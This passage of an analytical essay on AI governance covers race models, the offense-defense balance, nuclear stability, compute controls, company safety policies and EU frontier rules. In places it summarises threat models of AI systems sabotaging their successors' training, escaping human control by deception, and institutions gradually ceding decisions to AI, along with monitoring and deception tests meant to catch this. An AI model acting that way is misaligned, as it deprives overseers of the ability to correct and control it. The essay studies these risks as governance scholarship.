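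Researchers' expertise explains the field's beginnings better than its later direction. Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's director, had both studied the causes of war, so an early interest in rivalry was natural. But by 2025 GovAI was publishing on pathogens, corporate audits and the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and had found or trained people for these subjects. It also received 18,000 applications for its fellowships that year, up from 670 in 2023. Few of those applicants can have been experts on how states come to depend on their citizens, but Dafoe had already said in 2018 that the field should put substantial effort into recruiting scholars of constitutions and political systems rather than try to reinvent their work.

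## US–China rivalry, arms races and nuclear stability

Researchers have studied rivalry between states for longer and in more detail than any other part of structural risk, although GovAI no longer listed international security among its workstreams in 2025. Some of these researchers worked at GovAI, and others worked in security studies or at RAND, an American research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy. They describe three ways rivalry can lead to disaster. Developers may skip safety work to win a race, new technology may make attack easier than defence, and a nuclear state that fears for its arsenal may prepare to strike first.

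### Races that reward cutting corners

The basic model of an AI race is older than GovAI's research agenda. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

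A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team gains more from dropping precautions than from skill.

In one case, two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both start at safety level *s*, and one lowers its own level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ = ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* = *s*, so the team gains ε*s*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above 1/2, so both teams keep cutting safety until *s* = 1/2. The winner then causes a disaster half the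 time, and each team has the same even chance of winning as if both had kept every precaution.

For any number of teams in this situation, safety settles at µ/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
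|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams generally raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The most surprising result was that the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) complicates that result. In its model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. On balance, openness was less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead nearly settles the race. Whether rivals should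 disclose their progress therefore depends on facts about the technology that the model cannot provide.

In the 2013 model, each team also chooses its precautions only once and can't wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary GovAI paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge grows by chance from level one to level three, where the technology becomes safe. Until then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

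If two evenly matched states both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity. If one state instead deploys the weaker version early, it causes a disaster with probability δ, and with probability σ nothing happens and the contest continues. Deploying early is worthwhile only if *e*(1 − σ)/2 is greater than δ. With enmity at 0.3 and σ at one half, the state would accept a risk of disaster of up to 7.5 per cent on that attempt. This limit rises in proportion to enmity.

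The option to wait produces results that the older model could not, such as safer technology making the race more dangerous. With enmity at 0.3, for example, a leader and a laggard both hold back if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at once. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would raise the total danger because both states would stop waiting. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, since they may already be willing to deploy.

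The other main result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* concerns a state that has fallen behind. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it catches up, so the danger is greatest when the rivals are level. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles on what it already has, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. In all these cases, greater enmity either makes disaster more likely or has no effect.

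Stafford and colleagues cite the typology of accident, misuse and structure by name, which makes this a very direct case of uptake. GovAI researchers also proposed a remedy in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). Under their pact, the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

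None of these models has been tested much against history. Stafford and colleagues open with the American physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway, partly because they feared Nazi Germany was building one too. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, so a race with Germany cannot fully explain their decision. A better example is the US military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The harm fell mainly on the country that took the risk, which fits one of the paper's extensions.

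### When attack gets easier than defence

Even without an arms race, new technology that makes attack easier gives each state more reason to fear its neighbours and to attack before they do. Many people therefore asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed that the answer can change as both sides spend more, even if their spending stays equal.

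Their clearest case is the search for unknown flaws in software. If a system contains *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* while the defender independently finds and patches *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws, because it can exploit only those the defender missed. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 16 usable ones if each side finds 20, 25 if each finds 50, 16 again if each finds 80, and none if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because their findings overlap more as the searches become more thorough.

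When both sides have few troops along a border, an invader can mass its forces at a weak point, as Germany did in 1940 by going round the end of France's Maginot Line. When both sides have enough troops, the defender has no weak points left. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that drone swarms might follow this pattern too, but that missile defence probably would not. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they admitted that forecasts about attack and defence often fail. Before 1914, for example, most analysts missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had favoured defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that one can at least reason about the effects of having more of an existing weapon, whereas armies have to discover tactics for a new kind of weapon by trial and error.

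Later researchers have used this argument and found its weak points. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the argument favours defenders only if they invest. The objection is serious. In the example above, if the attacker finds all 100 flaws while the defender stays at 20, the attacker has 80 that the defender hasn't found. A business that can't afford the new tools may never reach the part of the curve where defence wins.

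Another doubt is whether it is useful to ask which side AI favours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the "balance" can mean how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does or how hard it is to carry out, and that the goal is to push it towards defence whichever side it favours now. In a model on GovAI's website, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attack has a middling advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and the wars that still break out are large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question, partly because a tool that finds flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. Researchers understand the mechanism well enough to debate it, but they cannot say how large an advantage attackers have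 against a given country or company.

### The fear of losing a nuclear deterrent

An advantage for attack would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their leading example of structural risk from this area, and wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible the example was. The debate they drew on had begun in security studies. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and in nuclear security.

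Researchers feared that AI could locate a state's missile launchers and so give that state a reason to fire first in a crisis. Geist and Lohn added that this could happen even if the tracking system did not work, as long as other states believed it did. A system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track launchers well enough to undermine a state's ability to retaliate. A second group, which included a prominent expert on fooling neural networks, disagreed. It argued that most learning systems are inherently open to manipulation, so a state could hide its launchers by feeding the tracker misleading signs. This objection is serious, but it is less reassuring if stability depends on what governments believe about their ability to retaliate, because a government cannot easily confirm that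 its decoys are working.

A state that fears a nuclear attack can also respond without launching first, but some of these responses create new dangers. Geist and Lohn described a Russian design for a nuclear-powered undersea drone that could cross the ocean largely by itself and devastate the American coast after a first strike on Moscow. The drone was meant to preserve deterrence, but unfamiliar weapons like it may make deterrence less stable than the old ones did.

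Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, generalized this reaction, arguing that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to hand dangerous tasks to AI. Combined with Geist and Lohn's argument, this implies a loop in which AI makes one state doubt its deterrent, the state automates its warning or response to compensate, and the automation makes a mistaken war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the machine was wrong. A successor who trusted an AI system too much might not question a false alarm. Such a system would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones.

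Horowitz acknowledged that nobody has the evidence to test these claims, because militaries have barely begun to add modern AI to nuclear systems. He also argued that the danger may change over time, because people tend to trust a new tool too much at first and sometimes too little later. The same system could therefore be hazardous in one decade and an improvement in the next. The risks could also make leaders more reluctant to automate.

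Governments have adopted more remedies here than anywhere else in the rivalry strand. Sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggested a further agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. The measures adopted are modest, since neither the declaration nor the Biden–Xi agreement is legally binding and a promise about human control is hard to verify. But in both, states accept the same restraint together, which a remedy for a structural problem requires.

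Much of this work came from people who would call their field security studies, and the literature on nuclear stability would probably exist without AI governance. But researchers in the two fields did work together. A 2019 journal issue on emerging technologies and stability included both Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper and one by Horowitz on autonomous weapons.

### Studying the danger and studying how to win

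The largest early investment in AI and national security went to CSET. Georgetown University opened the centre in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, about eighteen times what the foundation had given GovAI by July 2022. CSET has mainly studied computer chips, the supply of skilled researchers, Chinese technology policy, and the security and reliability of AI systems. It has a large staff for this field, and it translates Chinese policy documents that few American officials could otherwise read. The rivalry strand easily passes the third test on money and staff.

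Not all of this money paid for research on structural risk. Researchers can study how rivalry endangers everyone or how one country can gain an advantage. CSET published both kinds of work within a month of each other in late 2019. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania looked for practical ways for the United States to work with China and Russia on the safety of military AI. In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, Zwetsloot, who had by then joined CSET, and three colleagues examined how to persuade foreign graduates to stay. A country with more experts may also build safer systems, but the second report takes the rivalry as given and tries to improve one side's position in it. Research on using export controls to preserve an American lead belongs in the same category, whatever else such controls may achieve.

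By the definition of structural risk, only work on the shared danger should count as taking it up. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues qualify, and so do the studies of nuclear stability. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also qualify, because they examine how a US–China contest over AI with general, human-like abilities could itself cause instability. Work on how to win the race can even increase the danger if it leads each government to believe that the other is about to pull ahead.

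Some findings can serve either purpose. A reader in Washington could take the result about desperate laggards as a reason to push China so far behind that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues considered a version of this idea, in which third countries help the leader extend its lead or the laggard catch up, but warned against reading their results so broadly. They thought it might be more effective to build institutions that create trust, or to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially risky technology.

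### Does talk of a race cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, had raised a more basic worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talking about a race is risky even if no race is under way. It makes another country's progress look like a threat and makes it harder for researchers and officials on the two sides to cooperate on safety. It can also start a real race, with the usual pressure to cut corners. They urged researchers to present AI as a shared undertaking instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the modelling work well, since Armstrong and colleagues thank him for helpful discussions of their 2013 paper.

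The worry fits into that model. Enmity (*e*) is fixed there, but in reality it depends partly on what people read and hear. If talk of a race convinces both sides that losing would be catastrophic, *e* rises and both take fewer precautions. With two teams and no information, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half.

Defenders of this research can reply that governments did not need scholars to tell them about the rivalry. By 2022 the United States was subsidising chip factories at home and restricting sales to China, and China was investing heavily in its own chip industry. Scholars' silence would not have stopped this, and would have left officials with advice only from people who wanted to win. The reply is convincing for research on shared danger, which gives both sides reasons to hold back. It is a much weaker defence of reports on how to stay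 ahead, which give officials reasons to compete harder. Nobody has measured how much either kind of writing changed what governments did, so the size of the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared is unknown.

### Pacing proposals and the dialogue of 2026

In 2026 some of the competitors began to call for restraint. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on what rivals do, which is the source of the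 difficulty in the models.

Amodei's proposal resembles what race theorists recommend, but this is weak evidence that their research influenced him, because a chief executive can learn about competitive pressure from running a company. The research would be most useful for deciding what evaluators should reveal. Confirming that a rival is taking precautions makes it possible to keep an agreement, but revealing how capable the rival is could calm the race or intensify it, depending on how close the companies are and how decisive a small lead would be.

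Governments have gone less far. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. After President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what it calls superintelligence, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel resembles Horowitz's proposal of a few months earlier, although rival powers have used hotlines since the 1960s and the idea does not depend on a theory of AI. Within days of the summit, Trump also said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

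### What the rivalry research leaves out

Almost none of this work concerns people's loss of influence within their own countries. In the race models, the players are teams or states, and the outcomes that matter are who wins and whether there is a disaster. A government that won safely would receive the full prize even if it then no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or consent. The studies of attack and defence measure captured territory and unpatched software. Military researchers worry about people deferring to machines because the machines may be wrong, as when a future Petrov trusts a false alarm, but people's loss of influence would be a problem even if the machines were always right.

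This research came closest to addressing structural risk in a discussion of remedies. Geist and Lohn reported that at RAND's last workshop in 2017, one group suggested that a future AI system could run arms control by itself, monitoring the parties and ruling on violations with no human input. Such a system might reassure rivals who will never trust each other, but people would no longer decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

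## Compute controls, company safety policies and frontier regulation

From about 2022, much AI governance research turned to three kinds of tools: controls on computer chips, safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, and laws for frontier models. Researchers designed or refined many of these tools, and governments and companies adopted some of them, so the work clearly meets the tests of sustained effort and of designing remedies. But each kind of tool addressed a particular kind of harm, and structural risk was seldom the main one.

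### Why chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). The case for compute governance rests on how chips, which supply the compute, differ from the other two. Once a dataset or algorithm is published, anyone can easily copy it, but a chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this case most fully. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities.

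Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. They can also monitor a few bottlenecks in the supply chain, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

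No individual or university laboratory could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the United States chose in 2023, and a company could hardly do so unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues assume that a leading Nvidia chip runs at 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second and rents for about $5.60 an hour. On those assumptions, training would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost about $520 million, and a cluster of 20,000 chips would have to run for more than six months. (Sastry and colleagues say this much computing would cost at least $100 million, but on their assumptions $100 million would buy only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated amount used to train GPT-4.)

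Sastry and colleagues proposed three uses for control over chips. The first is visibility. Cloud companies could report very large customers, chipmakers could record sales in an international registry, and special hardware could let a developer prove how much training it had done without revealing its data. The second is allocation, steering chips towards some projects or countries and away from others. The third is enforcement. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can be linked together, or build chips that stop working without a valid licence. Sastry and colleagues called the enforcement ideas highly speculative and disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable.

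Most of these mechanisms are meant to stop a reckless or malicious developer from building something dangerous, but some directly address rivalry. During the Cold War, American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure to build more missiles. If each side could verify how the other was using its data centres, it would have less reason to assume the worst, though Sastry and colleagues accept that openness can also intensify a race under some conditions.

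Their most structural proposal is a compute reserve. A government or group of governments would buy most of the newest chips at market price and release them at a chosen pace. It might review the evidence every six months and, if AI was advancing faster than society could adapt, deliver only half of each order and hold back the rest. No developer would fall behind by slowing down, because the limit would apply to all of them. But the reserve would give its operators enormous power, and the stored chips would lose value. Still, it counts as a designed remedy for the rivalry strand.

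### Export controls and training thresholds

Governments have mostly used controls on chips for narrower purposes. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment needed to make them. It updated the rules a year later. The stated purpose was to slow an adversary's technology, especially military technology. Such controls take the rivalry as given, and they may also weaken compute governance over time. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without the United States, which would leave fewer shared bottlenecks that a future agreement could use. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before 2022.

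The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued rules to license AI chip exports worldwide, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved customers in China. Controls that change this often are a poor basis for a lasting agreement on the pace of AI development, whatever they achieve as trade policy.

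Training thresholds instead help regulators decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators use compute because a developer knows roughly how much a new model's training will take, while nobody can know in advance what the model will be able to do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. No known general model had crossed the higher threshold by early 2024. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act uses the same method with a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

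Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, used fewer than 10²³ operations. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly released models with a single chip and about $200. Sastry and colleagues answered that the newest and most capable models would probably still need the most compute. They therefore recommended that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They estimated that high-end data centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Exempting small-scale computing is a sensible safeguard against surveillance, but it also means that compute governance doesn't cover most ordinary uses of AI.

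### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Company safety policies base their requirements on a model's abilities, not on the compute used to train it. A company names an ability that would be dangerous, tests for it, and says in advance what safeguards it will need if the ability appears. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other developers followed. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds.

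A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response includes filters that block dangerous requests, constant attempts to break those filters, and security against model theft. The second threshold covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In that case, Anthropic would protect against a wider range of uses. It also recommends that developers in general defend their models even against well-resourced attackers.

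The third threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. A developer should then make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage, supported by monitoring, restricted access and tests of whether they deceive people. The fourth concerns AI that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company plans to log all critical development work and look for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and call for controls that even a chief executive could not get round.

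The fourth threshold is partly structural, because Anthropic's stated worries about automated research include rapid disruption to the global balance of power. But the safeguards are meant to stop theft, abuse by insiders and models with dangerous goals. None of the four thresholds measures how far people depend on AI in ordinary work or government. Anthropic says it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects, so this omission reflects the thresholds' limited scope.

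### Laws for frontier models

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for turning such practices into law. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, through misuse or accident. Such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and escaping human control by deception. They left out narrow systems, which they thought other rules could cover better.

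Three features of frontier models make them difficult to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in public use. Models also spread quickly through theft or open release, which lets people get round the original safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted expert bodies to set standards, developers to register and report their work, and regulators to make sure developers comply. Enforcement might require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one.

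They also proposed four initial standards. Developers should assess a model's dangerous abilities and how well they can control it, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the risk found, and keep watching for new risks after release. Later work filled in the details. For example, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considered how a regulator might require developers to assess risks and adopt safety and security measures.

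The choice of "misuse or accident" is striking because Jess Whittlestone, one of the six lead authors, had co-written the argument that any AI risk can have structural causes. *Frontier AI Regulation* is consistent with that argument in one respect, since it justifies regulation partly by the harms that developers may impose on society as they pursue innovation, which is a problem of incentives. But the harm it aims to prevent is still a dangerous act by a model or a user. Anderljung and colleagues presented their plan as one part of a broader set of policies, so leaving out the loss of human influence is a fault only if nobody else in the field took up the rest.

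### What "systemic risk" means in the European Union

The European Union wrote a similar approach into law in the AI Act, using the term "systemic risk", which sounds much closer to structural risk. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the chain of companies that build on or use the model.

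Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of both kinds of model must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to meet these duties.

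CSET lists the four risks that a company following the Code must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The company has to analyse each risk and keep mitigating it until it is acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, built its sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), around the same four risks. Manipulation comes closest to the influence strand, since somebody who deceives voters on a large scale takes away part of their say. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This definition doesn't cover cases where people could take a decision back but no longer have a practical reason to.

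ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points to an appendix to the Code with much broader types of risk than these four, including risks to fundamental rights and to the well-being of society, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A company could use that appendix to study how its model affects people's political influence. The Code therefore leaves room for parts of structural risk, though it gives priority to the four dangers, which testers can look for in a single model.

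Systemic and structural risk have different sources. Under the Act, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The European Commission (2025) describes them as risks from the most advanced models. Structural risk comes from a shared situation, so it can involve ordinary technology. If one company releases a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, the risk is systemic in the European sense, but it isn't structural if that company could have prevented it alone. If several companies release unsafe models because each would fall behind by waiting, the risk can be both. A slow change caused by thousands of firms using a modest model may be structural without being systemic.

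### A hypothetical case: 4,000 lawful decisions

In a hypothetical example, 4,000 European firms in insurance, accounting and freight each employ 100 office workers. Within two years, each firm replaces 30 of them with the same AI model, which processes claims and invoices correctly and lawfully. The developer trained the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. The model cannot help anyone build a weapon or carry out sabotage. Each firm runs it on eight rented chips.

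Together the firms have removed 120,000 jobs. A firm that refused would have saved 30 of them, or 0.025 per cent, and had higher costs than its rivals. The case therefore passes the 2019 test for structural risk. The workers lose pay, and they also lose some bargaining power, because a strike by the remaining staff would no longer stop claims processing. This loss of bargaining power is only a small part of the influence strand and not a catastrophe in itself. But if the instruments could detect and slow such a loss, they would have to start with cases like this.

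| Instrument | What triggers it | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sale of advanced chips to a restricted buyer | No restricted buyer is involved |
| Training thresholds | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Training used half as much |
| Checks on cloud customers | One customer renting enough chips for frontier training | Each firm rents eight chips |
| Company safety policy | Help with weapons, sabotage or very fast research | The model has none of these abilities |
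| EU designation | The Commission finds an impact equivalent to that of a top model | Possible, but not automatic |

A chip registry might show that 32,000 chips were in use, more than in the large cluster described earlier, but it would not show whether they had replaced any people. Sastry and colleagues think regulating every use of a model is neither feasible nor desirable, and they are probably right on privacy grounds.

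Designation by the European Commission is the only serious possibility among the five. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Reach also counts under an annex to the Act, which presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 4,000 firms are below that threshold, but the Commission could still designate the model at its discretion, or the number of users could grow.

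Designation would then put the duty on the model's provider. The provider might investigate harm to society and report that every customer was using the model safely. It could refuse to serve firms that cut staff, but they could switch to another modest model. The European Commission's chapter applies only to providers of designated models, so it does not cover the 4,000 firms, whose decisions produce the effect.

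Other laws would partly apply. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, which include software that selects job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss, but these duties don't cover a firm's decision to manage with fewer employees. European employment law would often require a firm to consult workers' representatives before dismissing 30 of 100 staff at once. But each firm would consult separately, and a firm that didn't replace people who left might not have to consult at all.

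The example shows that a government could have all of these instruments working perfectly and still have no way to notice this kind of loss, let alone reverse it. It doesn't show that the instruments are badly designed, because it is a deliberately unfavourable case that their designers never meant them to handle.

### Do rules for everyone count as structural remedies?

Defenders of frontier regulation can reply that it addresses structural risk where the pressure falls on developers, because a law that makes every company test its models removes the advantage of skipping tests. Sastry and colleagues argue similarly that a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on, whereas a rule that binds all of them could solve the coordination problem. They doubt, however, that rival geopolitical blocs would accept such a rule. On this view, a safety test can be a structural remedy even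 if it is designed to detect a risk of accident or misuse, because competition is part of why companies skip tests.

The original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, regardless of what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each level of ability required a set of protections, and that Anthropic would stop development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level.

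On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding safety pledge. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the company would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or if there was strong evidence that every developer of highly capable models had robust safeguards. It would not necessarily delay if competitors were advancing with weaker protections. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Anthropic still listed an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

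Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It thought the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers, with similar standards across countries to prevent a race to the bottom.

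As Dafoe had argued, competitive pressure is greatest when rivals are close. Anthropic's earlier promise to delay was supposed to hold under that pressure. Under the new policy, Anthropic may still choose to pause when rivals are close, but it no longer promises to do so if some of them are careless.

The explanation also suited the company's interests, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it described had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", but a company that wanted more freedom would give the same reason. Tech Newsday also noted that the revision coincided with a meeting at which the US defence secretary reportedly told Anthropic to relax its limits on military use or risk losing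 a $200 million contract. The timing alone doesn't show that the meeting caused the change, but rivals were not the only source of pressure.

If Anthropic's reason was sincere, the case supports half of the reply. It is good evidence that a voluntary policy is weak against competition and that a common rule would have a better chance, but not that the existing common rules were enough. When Anthropic changed its policy, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, since January 2026. Both cover Anthropic and its main American competitors, yet Anthropic still did not think an unconditional pledge was safe to keep.

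The design of these laws helps explain why. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets them choose their own thresholds. Under the European Code, a company should stop if its systemic risks are not acceptable, but the company proposes the criteria for acceptability, subject to supervision by the Commission. A cautious developer can therefore still face a rival with looser criteria. A common limit, or a regulator that made everyone's criteria equally strict, would relieve the pressure much more.

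Rules that bind all developers can thus remedy the part of the rivalry strand that concerns companies. They would do little in the hypothetical case of the 4,000 firms, which compete on price and speed. A well-tested model lets those firms automate more, because they have less to fear from its mistakes.

### Preparing society for the models that get through

Some researchers in the field saw that controls on developers would not be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had three authors from GovAI, including Anderljung and Lennart Heim, who had helped lead the work on frontier regulation and on compute. The paper observed that controls weaken as models get cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By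 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Regulating ever smaller developers would be impractical and intrusive.

Their alternative is to take as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and to reduce the damage. They divided the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Compute controls and company policies act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails, for instance, a company can make its staff's addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents so that stolen files are worth less.

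Bernardi and colleagues applied the scheme to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The loss of control belongs to the influence strand, and they cite Dafoe's 2018 agenda for it. In their scenario, nobody has to intend harm. An institution compares costs and benefits and gives a decision to AI because it seems faster or better. Others do the same, until AI systems replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders. The AI systems' work may then become so hard for people to check that institutions use AI auditors too, which makes them more dependent on AI. The paper therefore passes the test of analysing a mechanism.

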